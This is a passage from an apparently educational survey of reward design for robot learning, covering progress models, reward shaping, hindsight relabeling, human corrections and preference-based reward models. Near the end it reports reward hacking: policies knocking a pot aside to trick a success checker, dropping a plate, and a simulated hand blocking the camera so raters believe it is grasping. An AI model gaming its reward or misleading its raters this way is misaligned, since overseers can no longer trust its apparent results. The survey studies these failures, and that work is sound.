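### What the robots learned

Tan and colleagues compared three ways of training a policy. The table lists how many attempts each method took to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

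| Training | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Attempts | Success, 8 real tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, completion reward | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Reinforcement learning, Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

The simulated results are about what one would expect from the theorem. The policy reached nearly the same success rate with either reward, but it needed 30% fewer attempts with shaping. On real robots, in tasks such as capping a pen or closing an electrical circuit, the final success rate was 27 percentage points higher with shaping. Real-robot training is short, so the policies that learned from completion alone had probably not finished learning.

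The abstract of *Robo-Dopamine* reports that the policy reached 95% success after 150 attempts, or about an hour of robot time, but by the definition used in the table it reached about 76%. The method also needed more human input than the single demonstration, which only adapts the progress model. The real-robot policies started from another 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person corrected unsafe actions during training. Training the larger version of the progress model took about two weeks on 128 high-end graphics processors, although that training is shared across every task that uses the model.

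Nie and colleagues report larger gains in simulation. They use potential-based shaping with their own progress model and compare policies after a fixed amount of practice. Across 40 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks with written instructions, the success rate was on average 18 percentage points higher with shaping than with the completion reward alone. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, the success rate on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0% with shaping and 23.3% with the completion reward alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0% and 66.7%.

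### Failures made to order

Successful recordings contain few examples of things going wrong. Robo-Dopamine gets examples of setbacks by comparing frames from a successful recording in reverse order. But Nie and colleagues point out that, in methods like this, a reversed demonstration can't show a failure that the original didn't contain. For example, a clean recording of someone placing a cup doesn't show the cup lying on its side, even when played backward.

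Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, produced failures in a simulator. Their program finds a way to grasp an object, plans a path and carries out five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It then sabotages some of the attempts:

- For collisions, it turns off collision avoidance in the planner.
- For missed grasps, it shifts the target so that the gripper closes on air.
- For drops, it twists the arm at random while it carries the object.
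- For jerky motion, it adds noise to the joints at every step.
- For recoveries, it lets the arm collide and then plans a new path to the goal.

The progress label rises until the failure and then falls. In a recovery, it dips and climbs again. The program also checks that the intended failure happened, since a shifted gripper sometimes grasps the object anyway. This produced about 12,500 episodes without hand labeling, though only 255 were recoveries. Fang and colleagues added recordings from other collections for a total of about 27,000.

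On a scale from 0 to 1, DenseReward's estimates were off by 0.081 on average, or 0.131 when the researchers left failures out of its training. The best existing model was off by 0.230, but the comparison favors DenseReward because the correct answers follow its own labeling scheme. On the real-robot recordings in the test, DenseReward's error rose to 0.259. Fang and colleagues also had an arm choose each small movement by trying 28 candidates in simulation and taking the one the model scored highest. Averaged over three objects, the gripper's closest distance to the object was about 23 cm, which was the best result of the models tested but still much too far away for a grasp.

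For reinforcement learning on LIBERO, Fang and colleagues keep the simulator's completion reward and add the progress score after every block of five actions. They describe the completion reward as the anchor for the objective. The simulator can check directly whether the object is in the right place, whereas the progress score is only a model's estimate from images, so a policy trained on that score alone could score highly by finding states that the model overrates.

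Their formula rewards the level of progress instead of its change, so the theorem doesn't apply. They scale these rewards to total at most 1 over a whole attempt, the same as the completion reward. This is much safer than the reward for the hovering can, but it can still reward delay. Suppose an attempt can last 300 steps and the discount factor is 0.99 per 5-step block. Waiting at a progress of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 5/300 = 0.015 per block, while delaying the completion reward by a block lowers its value by only about 0.01, so the best plan is to wait and finish late.

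On LIBERO, any gain over the completion reward alone was small. Fang and colleagues call the results "competitive or improved" and give no overall figure. The policy had already learned from LIBERO demonstrations, so it probably succeeded often enough for the completion reward to be informative by itself. The model had also trained on LIBERO recordings, so its scores should have been better there than in an unfamiliar setting.

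The gains on a real arm were larger. Success at stacking cups rose from 40% to 80% after only about 20 practice attempts, and success at putting a ball in a basket rose from 30% to 70% after about 10. Each figure comes from ten trials, so either improvement alone could be partly luck. Here the reward per step was the progress score minus 1. A robot that waits at a score of 0.9 loses 0.1 per step until it finishes the task, so it has no incentive to delay.

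### Slow learning and missing preferences

The theorem is about the best possible policy, which a robot may never find. If a potential is a first guess, the robot has to unlearn a bad one. For example, a potential that rises as the arm pushes a can into the cereal box will at first teach the arm to push, and the arm will need enough experience of going around the box to correct this. Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they skipped the demonstration that adapts their model to a new task. The model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones, and success fell from 85.0% to 63.2%. Some of that drop may have come from errors in judging whether the task was complete, which potential-based shaping can't fix.

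Even an accurate potential can give confusing rewards for small movements. With γ = 0.98, moving from a potential of 0.90 to 0.91 gives a reward of 0.98 × 0.91 − 0.90 = −0.008. The arm is penalized for making progress, though it would lose more by standing still. Subtracting 1 from the potential of every unfinished state changes the reward for the same movement to +0.012. Both versions have the same best policy, but a learner with little experience may do better with the second.

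Good potentials don't always help much either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which trained a humanoid robot to run, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with adding reward directly. With shaping, though, training depended less on the size of the extra reward.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the original goal. If the completion reward doesn't account for clearance, shaping won't fix that. In Robo-Dopamine, the goal is an estimate, so the best policy is one that brings the estimate to 0.95. *RARM* (2026), which builds a dense reward from a single demonstration, warns that progress models can give high scores to states that look right but are physically wrong. A block resting on top of its pegs may look inserted from the front. If the model scores it at 0.96, the robot receives the completion reward, and shaping doesn't correct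 the error.

### How much of the demonstrated path survives

Progress models learn to measure progress from particular ways of doing a task, so they might score a good route that no demonstrator took as no progress. Tan and colleagues measure progress by position in a successful recording, and Nie and colleagues measure it partly by elapsed time. *DenseReward* bases it on the five phases of a planned movement. The standard test, which has models put the frames of unseen recordings in order, is also biased toward familiar methods. Robo-Dopamine's larger model got the order nearly right, with an average correlation of about 0.95, but this shows only that it recognizes familiar ways of succeeding.

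The reward formula determines whether this affects the final policy. Suppose the demonstrated route reaches a progress of 0.9 after 10 steps but then needs a slow alignment and finishes at step 110. An unfamiliar route finishes at step 60, but the model doesn't recognize it and gives it a score of 0 until the end. With γ = 0.98, the returns are:

| Reward | Demonstrated route | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
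| Completion only | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Completion and potential-based shaping | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Completion and raw progress | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Potential-based shaping may lead the robot to learn the demonstrated route first, but the faster route still has a higher return if the robot finds it. Rewarding raw progress permanently gives the demonstrated route the higher return.

A policy trained on raw progress can still improve on its demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to travel to a target, using demonstrations that all visited five unnecessary waypoints first. A policy that imitated the demonstrations copied the detours, but practice with the progress reward soon brought it close to the direct route. A move straight toward the target can reduce the predicted number of remaining steps by more than one, so the direct route earned more reward than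 the detour. This worked because the model could detect that the point was getting closer. When an arm has to turn a block around before inserting it, there may be no similar sign of progress to detect.

Nie and colleagues try to make the score less dependent on clean demonstrations. A model that learns to equate progress with elapsed time may score a robot as steadily advancing when it is stuck or has just dropped something. They therefore added real attempts with setbacks and labeled only comparisons within each attempt. When a cup slips from the gripper, the labeler only has to judge that the task is less done than before the slip, not whether it is 20% or 30% done. In the 30-minute insertion tests, policies trained with this model succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for those trained with Robometer, an earlier progress model.

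Potential-based shaping cancels useful preferences in the demonstrations along with the demonstrators' bad habits. If people carried the can well clear of the bottle in every recording, a progress model might score states near the bottle lower. But the best policy would still be the quickest route without a collision, even if it passes a millimeter from the bottle.

Tan and colleagues' real robots could learn such a preference another way, because their training also penalized actions that differed from the demonstrations and from human corrections. A robot trained this way may keep its distance from the bottle because its demonstrators did, but only the imitation penalty discourages it from moving closer, since the reward favors doing so whenever that saves a step.

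## Completion rewards, with and without demonstrations

Kim and colleagues' can-carrying arm failed with a completion reward. Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm learned from such a reward only when its attempts began partway along a working controller's path. The reward was just as sparse from these starting points, but the arm completed the task often enough to learn from it.

### Learning from a miss

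*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to get useful rewards from failed attempts. Suppose an arm has to push a box to a marked spot, but the box stops 20 cm to the left. The same movements would have succeeded if the mark had been where the box stopped.

To use this, the policy and the critic take the goal as an input along with the state. Training then repeats these steps:

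1. Choose a goal position for the box and run one attempt.
2. Store every step in the replay buffer with that goal and its reward, which is 0 if the box is at the goal after the step and −1 if it isn't.
3. Pick a position that the box actually reached during the attempt, such as its final one.
4. Store every step a second time with that position as the goal, and recalculate the rewards. The recorded movements stay the same.
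5. Train on a random mix of the original and relabeled steps.

Relabeling works because the goal affected which actions the arm chose, but not how the box moved in response. It requires an off-policy algorithm, since the arm would have acted differently if it had been aiming for the new position. Andrychowicz and colleagues used DDPG, which, like Soft Actor-Critic, has an actor, a critic and a replay buffer. The policy first learns to reach places where the box tends to end up by accident, and can then progress to harder goals.

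"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates the benefit of relabeling with a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string and the goal is a particular string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so a learner will practically never hit the right one by chance. An ordinary algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

The main tests used a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints. It had to push a box, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG alone solved none of these tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped a little with sliding but not with the other two. With relabeling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. The best version relabeled each step with several positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. On a real Fetch arm, the lifting policy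 succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in the box's position.

The full training schedule included at least 160,000 attempts, which would take a real arm more than 18 days at ten seconds each.

Relabeling also can't supply experience that the arm never has. If the box never leaves the table, every relabeled goal is on the table too. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore started half of the lifting attempts from one recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found that this state was unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the lifting task without the recorded state. Relabeling alone failed every time, and a method that added demonstrations did far better.

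The method also needs a program to identify which goal a failed attempt reached. This is easy when the goal is a set of coordinates. If the goal is a plug in a socket, though, the robot learns from a failed attempt only how to leave the plug somewhere else, which may help little with the last millimeter of insertion.

### Why distance did worse than success

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with several dense ones. Some penalized the distance between the object and the goal, and others rewarded each reduction in it. The researchers tried squaring the distances, rescaling them, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper toward the object. The arm didn't learn any of the three tasks with these rewards, with or without relabeling.

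They suggest two reasons. A distance reward doesn't match their goal, which was for the object to end up within a certain radius of the target. It also penalizes clumsy exploration. An unskilled arm that touches the box will often push it the wrong way and lose reward, so it may do better by leaving the box alone, as some of their arms learned to do. With the binary reward, a box 30 cm from the target earns the same reward as a box 10 cm away, so the arm isn't penalized for pushing it the wrong way.

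This is good evidence against using distance as the whole reward, but weaker evidence against dense rewards in general, because the distance terms replaced the success signal, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it. Popov and colleagues successfully used their staged formula to train an arm to stack bricks. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but argue that finding it can take so much knowledge of the task that programming the movement directly may be no harder.

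### A cost for every step

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses neither relabeling nor demonstrations. The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, which ends the attempt. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the fastest one.

A penalty per step can lead a robot to end the attempt without completing the task. Vasan and colleagues prevent this by not counting a timeout as the end of the attempt. After a timeout, the robot moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the step count continues, with an extra penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

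They compared this with two other rewards on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target and stay there. The dense reward was minus the distance to the target when the arm was outside it and +1 when the arm was inside. The other sparse reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. They ran training 30 times with each reward. Learning was fastest with the dense reward and slowest and least steady with the cost per step. But the final policies trained with the cost per step reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. In the hard version, they also collected more of the dense reward than policies trained on it.

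The best policy for the dense reward by definition collects the most of it, so training with that reward had evidently stopped short of the best policy. Sparsity probably doesn't explain why the per-step penalty did better, because the other sparse reward also did worse than the penalty. More likely, the penalty did better because it discouraged slowness directly and because an attempt ended only when the arm had almost stopped moving, a condition the other two rewards lacked.

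Learning still depended at first on reaching the goal by luck. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached it in 20,000 steps and judged ten times to be enough. At that rate, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 50 successes, and a random batch of 256 steps contains one in roughly every eighth update. The count also depended on the time limit. A real Franka arm hit its target about 13 times with a limit of three or six seconds but only about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds, perhaps because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions.

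An untrained arm falls far short of this standard on the can task. With the invented odds of one success in 160,000 attempts and 200 steps per attempt, it would succeed once in 32 million steps, whereas the standard is once in 2,000 steps.

The researchers chose four tasks that real robots could learn this way from camera images:

| Robot | Task | Lucky hits per 20,000 steps | Hours of robot experience |
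|---|---|---|---|
| UR5 arm | Reach a red target on a screen | 14.4 | 1.1 |
| Franka arm | Bring a wrist camera close to a bean bag | about 13 | 1.1 |
| Create, on wheels | Drive up to a green sticky note | 18.8 | 1.25 |
| Vector, on wheels | Approach and face its charger | 11 | 4.4 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with five training runs each. The training times exclude resets and battery charging. The Vector robot took longer than the "two to three hours" in the paper's abstract. The Franka's 60,000 steps at 25 per second come to only 40 minutes, so its reported time may be a mistake. On the two arms, the policies were slightly faster and stayed on target longer than ones trained with a dense reward.

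None of these tasks involves grasping. An arm moving at random will point its camera at a bean bag fairly often but will hardly ever plug in a cable.

### Twenty demonstrations and a person at the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real robot arms to do tasks that random movement would almost never complete, such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard or a timing belt onto its pulleys. Their system, HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combines a completion reward with three kinds of human input.

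A person first steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images then provides the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations before training. During training, the person watches and can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions. The off-policy learning algorithm draws half of each batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from a buffer of practice on the robot.

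Tasks that involved grasping also had a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing. In the Jenga task, where the robot had to whip a block out of the tower, a person judged success at the end of each attempt.

Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained other policies by imitation, in most tasks with as many attempts and a similar number of corrections:

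| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Assemble car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

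Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train. The policies finish faster than those trained by imitation because discounting makes a later success worth less. For the memory card, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times a second, so at the start of an attempt, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 and one after 8.3 seconds about 0.08.

The classifiers were right on 95% to 99% of test images, but even small error rates add up over an attempt. If a classifier with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, about 95% of failed 100-step attempts would contain at least one false success. The robots couldn't have learned so well with that many false successes, so the mistakes were probably concentrated in images that looked almost like success. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples of misleading images for some tasks.

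The demonstrations take only minutes to record, but a person has to supervise the training. In several tasks, someone also put the objects back by hand after each attempt. People took control less often as the policies improved and had stopped doing so by the end. Luo and colleagues don't report how long people spent on corrections in total, but someone had to be available for nearly all of the training.

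### What demonstrations add

For three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues tested what happens with less human help:

| Human help | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reward can only rank behavior that the robot has experienced. Demonstrations include successes, so the critic has examples of reward from the start and can learn which earlier states lead to reward. The recorded grasp in the Fetch experiments helped in a similar but more limited way, by getting the arm past the hardest part of the task.

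A robot can learn from demonstrations and still end up moving differently. Luo and colleagues also tried DAPG, a method that pulls the policy toward the demonstrated actions throughout training. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded 8% of the time with the memory card, 18% with the dashboard and 72% with flipping. HIL-SERL doesn't pull its policies toward the demonstrations, so they can drop the slow or awkward parts. More demonstrations don't necessarily help a policy that only imitates. For flipping, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. With a reward, the robot could learn which of its small variations made the object land properly.

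Corrections show the robot how to recover from mistakes, which most demonstrations don't. A skilled operator rarely jams a dashboard panel against its pins, so even 200 demonstrations may contain little about getting it free. A robot that is still learning often jams the panel, and a correction shows it how to free the panel from that exact position. This may be why demonstrations alone failed completely on the dashboard task.

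Luo and colleagues advise human operators against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, because the critic then overestimates how good the situation was. If a person always rescues the arm from a bad position, that position reliably leads to success in the recorded experience.

Researchers still rely on this kind of help. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method for using corrections, also starts each of its five real-robot tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and has a person correct the arm during training.

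### Starting from a model that has seen many demonstrations

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because it learns from large collections of recorded robot behavior, it can sometimes provide the early successes that would otherwise require a person. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) tested this on simulated tasks with simplified, sparse rewards, where PPO alone often learned nothing useful in a practical amount of time. Occasional suggestions from a VLA early in training raised success rates on every task, including one the VLA hadn't trained on. The policy often kept improving after the suggestions stopped.

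The more common approach is to train the VLA itself. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) first trains the OpenVLA-OFT model to imitate demonstrations, then trains it in simulation with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its algorithm, a version of GRPO, has no critic. It runs eight attempts from the same starting situation and compares each result with the group's average. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action in a successful attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and every action in a failed one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes actions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the results don't differ, so the algorithm discards the group and samples another.

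| Tasks | Success after imitation | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, 1 demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 two-armed tasks, 1,000 demonstrations each | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| 4 tasks on real arms, trained only in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

On LIBERO, practicing after one demonstration per task worked better than imitating 50 demonstrations per task. The single demonstration was essential because the model's success rate without it was 0%, which left it no successes to learn from.

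Li and colleagues examined this dependence on five of the RoboTwin tasks. With no demonstrations, the policies stayed at 0% no matter how much they practiced. With 100 demonstrations per task, practice raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it rose from 28.2% to 50.4%. On the hardest task, picking up two bottles, the policy with 100 demonstrations started at 1.2% and reached only 4.3%. At a success rate of 1.2%, only about one in eleven groups of eight attempts contains a success, so the robot spends most of its practice on groups that the program discards. But the starting rate doesn't fully explain the gains, since two other tasks both started at about 10%, and one rose to 51.6% while the other rose only to 18.8%.

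A policy that succeeds early in training can also stop succeeding. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that standard algorithms such as PPO and Soft Actor-Critic can make unstable changes to very large vision-language-action models, after which every attempt fails. No attempt then earns the completion reward, so the reward can't guide the policy back to success.

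A real robot can now learn quickly when the starting policy is good and the algorithm is stable. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned VLAs to succeed in 30 out of 30 trials on every task evaluated, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot practice. Thirty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and the 19.1 minutes don't include the model's original training.

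Some researchers still choose a dense reward for particular tasks. *BEE* (2026) uses a completion reward for plugging in a phone charger, hanging up a snack and placing a bowl, but for aligning a cloth with a target area, it rewards each improvement in alignment, much as a progress model would.

### Fast, slow, lifted or pushed

In SimpleVLA-RL, a slow success earns the same reward as a quick one. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that the policy also stops learning from such rewards once nearly every attempt succeeds, and adds a reward for saving steps. *π\*0.6* (2025) instead subtracts 1 per step, as Vasan and colleagues did, and applies a large penalty if the attempt fails. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) estimates the chance of success and the efficiency of each movement separately, and gives efficiency more weight once success is likely. On three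 real two-armed tasks, its success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%.

Speed is easy to add to a reward because a program can count steps, but other aspects of how a robot does a task are harder to specify. One RoboTwin task is to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. After practice with the completion reward, Li and colleagues' policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in a task of placing one object beside another.

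Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut" and present it as the discovery of a more efficient solution than the one in the demonstrations. They explain that the policy is free to find either solution because a successful push earns the same reward as a successful grasp. They don't say how often the policy pushed or whether people would mind. Pushing is probably fine for a sealed can on a smooth table, but not for an open can or a table that scratches easily, and the completion reward is the same in all these cases.

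A policy trained with another algorithm, RL-ZVP, learned a worse shortcut in the same task. According to *Prism-GRPO* (2026), the policy knocked the pot out of place and the success checker counted this as a success, presumably because the pot ended up close enough to the can. RL-ZVP had the higher official success rate on this task, but many of its successes came from this shortcut. *Prism-GRPO* also compares attempts with the same outcome by how well the robot carried them out, and its policies used the shortcut far less often.

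Dense rewards can leave the same gap. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated robot placing a plate was rewarded for closeness to the goal and given a large bonus for success. It learned to drop the plate because that reduced the distance quickly. With an added penalty for damage, it reached the goal with much less damage. Imitation isn't a reliable safeguard either. The researchers tested GR00T, a VLA, on four kitchen tasks, and it completed 73% of its attempts but only 18% safely.

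## Rewards learned from people comparing clips

A completion reward is the same whether the arm lifts a can or pushes it, but a person who watches both attempts can pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into a reward. Their raters watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose one from each pair. A neural network then learned to give every step a reward that would explain the choices. The raters only had to recognize better behavior, without demonstrating it or writing a formula for it.

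### From a choice to a reward

The network, called a reward model, takes in what the robot observed and did at one step and outputs a number. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's score. If clip A scores R_A and clip B scores R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is modeled as

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Elo system for predicting the winner of a chess game from the difference between two players' ratings. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

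Training maximizes the probability of the choices people made. The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. If a rater can't compare two clips, the program leaves the pair out.

Suppose the arm carries the can quickly past the bottle with a centimeter to spare in clip A, and swings wide in clip B. The model scores A at 2 and B at 1, which gives B a 0.27 probability of being chosen. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the rater had chosen A. Training therefore raises the rewards for the steps in B and lowers those for the steps in A. If the scores become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, the probability of B rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60. We can't tell from this one choice whether the rater cared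 about clearance or speed. Separating the two requires other pairs of clips that differ in only one of them.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes B's initial probability from 0.27 to 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.29. The difference is small here, but the assumption keeps every probability above 5%, so one mistaken key press can't distort the model much.

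The probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change them if the clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore can't establish whether an ordinary step is worth +1 or −1, although the sign can determine whether finishing is better than hovering. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling the rewards to average zero and giving every attempt the same length. They fixed the length because an early ending, such as when the robot falls over, would have given away information about the task.

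Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot practices, using the current reward model as its reward.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from this practice and sends them to a rater. It favors pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

Raters have to keep comparing clips during training because the robot gets into situations that the early clips didn't show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally kept repeating.

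### An hour of judgments

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes. Human labels were half to fully as efficient as labels computed from the true reward, except on one task, where they were better. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run.

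In one task, a simple arm had to bring its tip to a target. The instructions told raters to prefer the clip in which the tip was closer, and explained how to compare a clip in which the distance stayed moderate with one in which it varied. These instructions nearly restated the benchmark's distance formula, so the test shows that people can apply a stated criterion, but not that the method can discover an unstated one. The benchmark's formulas also penalized large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because raters can't see torque in a video.

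A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot was a better test of the method's purpose, because the benchmark had no reward for it. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip, which produced a much less elegant flip. But the robot needed about 70 hours of practice. A simulator can run that quickly, while a real robot would need nearly three days without a break.

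### PEBBLE and its scripted teacher

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced practice and labeling partly by having the robot first explore without human feedback, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. The first clips then show varied movements, which are easier to judge than random twitching.

PEBBLE also uses Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from stored experience. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward for every step in the replay buffer so that the critic doesn't learn from outdated rewards. This doesn't help if the rater's standards change, because the old choices still influence the reward model.

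On six Meta-World manipulation tasks, PEBBLE matched the success rate of Soft Actor-Critic trained directly on the benchmark's reward. It used up to 10,000 comparisons for four tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, and up to 50,000 for the other two. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours, and 50,000 would take 42 to 69 hours.

Nobody spent that time, because a program made the choices. This *scripted teacher* added up the benchmark's dense reward over each clip and chose the clip with the higher total. PEBBLE's clips were only ten steps long. *CLARIFY* (2025), a later study, showed human raters 50-step clips as 1.5-second videos for tasks that included turning a dial in Meta-World. At that speed, PEBBLE's clips would last 0.3 seconds, probably too short for a person to judge.

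A scripted teacher can be used only if someone has already written the dense reward. PEBBLE's manipulation results therefore show that an algorithm can recover a known reward from comparisons, but not that it can learn preferences nobody has written down. The results are still useful, because an algorithm that can't recover a known reward from thousands of consistent answers is unlikely to learn well from a person's answers. Scripted teachers also let researchers repeat the training many times.

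*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher and fewer labels on six Meta-World tasks, four of them different from the original six. PEBBLE's average success rate was 53% after a million steps, and SENIOR's additions raised this to 86%. One addition is to choose pairs of clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions, which people should find easier to compare. Tests with a scripted teacher can't measure that benefit, because every pair is equally easy for a script to compare.

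Some scripted teachers are programmed to make mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around them because evaluating every algorithm with real people would be too slow. *RIME* (2024) defines these teachers, which may call a tie when two clips earn nearly the same reward, skip a pair when both earn very little, give more weight to the end of a clip, or reverse their choice with a fixed probability. They can imitate a careless or shortsighted rater, but they all base their choices on the engineered reward, so they can't imitate someone who wants something that reward leaves out.

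*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most research on human preferences in robotics still uses scripted teachers based on a known reward instead of people, because of the cost.

### When people disagree with the formula

Good results with human raters don't guarantee good results with a scripted teacher, or the reverse. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on the same tasks and found that they often disagreed. In a maze task, people considered the robot's heading, but the scripted teacher didn't. Some older methods also performed much worse with human labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), however, found that one method did much worse with a scripted teacher.

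Human labels worked well on the two simulated arm tasks in *Preference Transformer*, lifting an object and moving a can. The average success rate was 74.7% with a reward learned from people and 78.6% with the benchmark's reward. The researchers did the labeling themselves, spending at most ten minutes on each dataset's 100 or 500 comparisons. For 500, that allows little more than a second per comparison. The policies learned entirely from existing recordings of the tasks, so the comparisons only had to help them tell better movements from worse ones.

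*Residual Reward Models* (2025) recruited five volunteers and showed them each clip's true return to help with close comparisons. Even so, the paper describes comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These choices would count as errors under a scripted teacher.

People can also correct a bad reward formula by comparing clips. In *PEBBLE*, a simulated two-legged robot earned the maximum benchmark score while walking on one leg. It learned to walk on both legs from 200 comparisons made by the researchers.

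Raters who developed the algorithm may give unusually consistent answers. *PAWS* (2026) used ten raters from outside the research team. Each made 50 comparisons per task for two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. With those labels, both versions of its method did better than most of the alternatives at opening the door.

In *CRED* (2026), participants made six comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the learned rewards on physical robots. For the tabletop task, the researchers measured accuracy against weights they had chosen themselves, such as −2.0 for each point of the arm's path above electronics and −0.1 for each point above fruit. This tested how well the method recovered the researchers' priorities from participants' choices, rather than how well it learned the participants' own wishes.

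### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI also reported a case in which human judgment produced a misspecified reward. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and raters watched it through one camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Raters approved of these clips, so the reward model gave the apparent grasp high rewards. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

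As with the flipped brick, the reward depended on something that usually accompanies success but can occur without it. More comparisons from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident. A scripted teacher that reads the positions of the fingers and the object wouldn't have made this mistake, so a benchmark that uses scripted teachers can't measure how often human raters make it.

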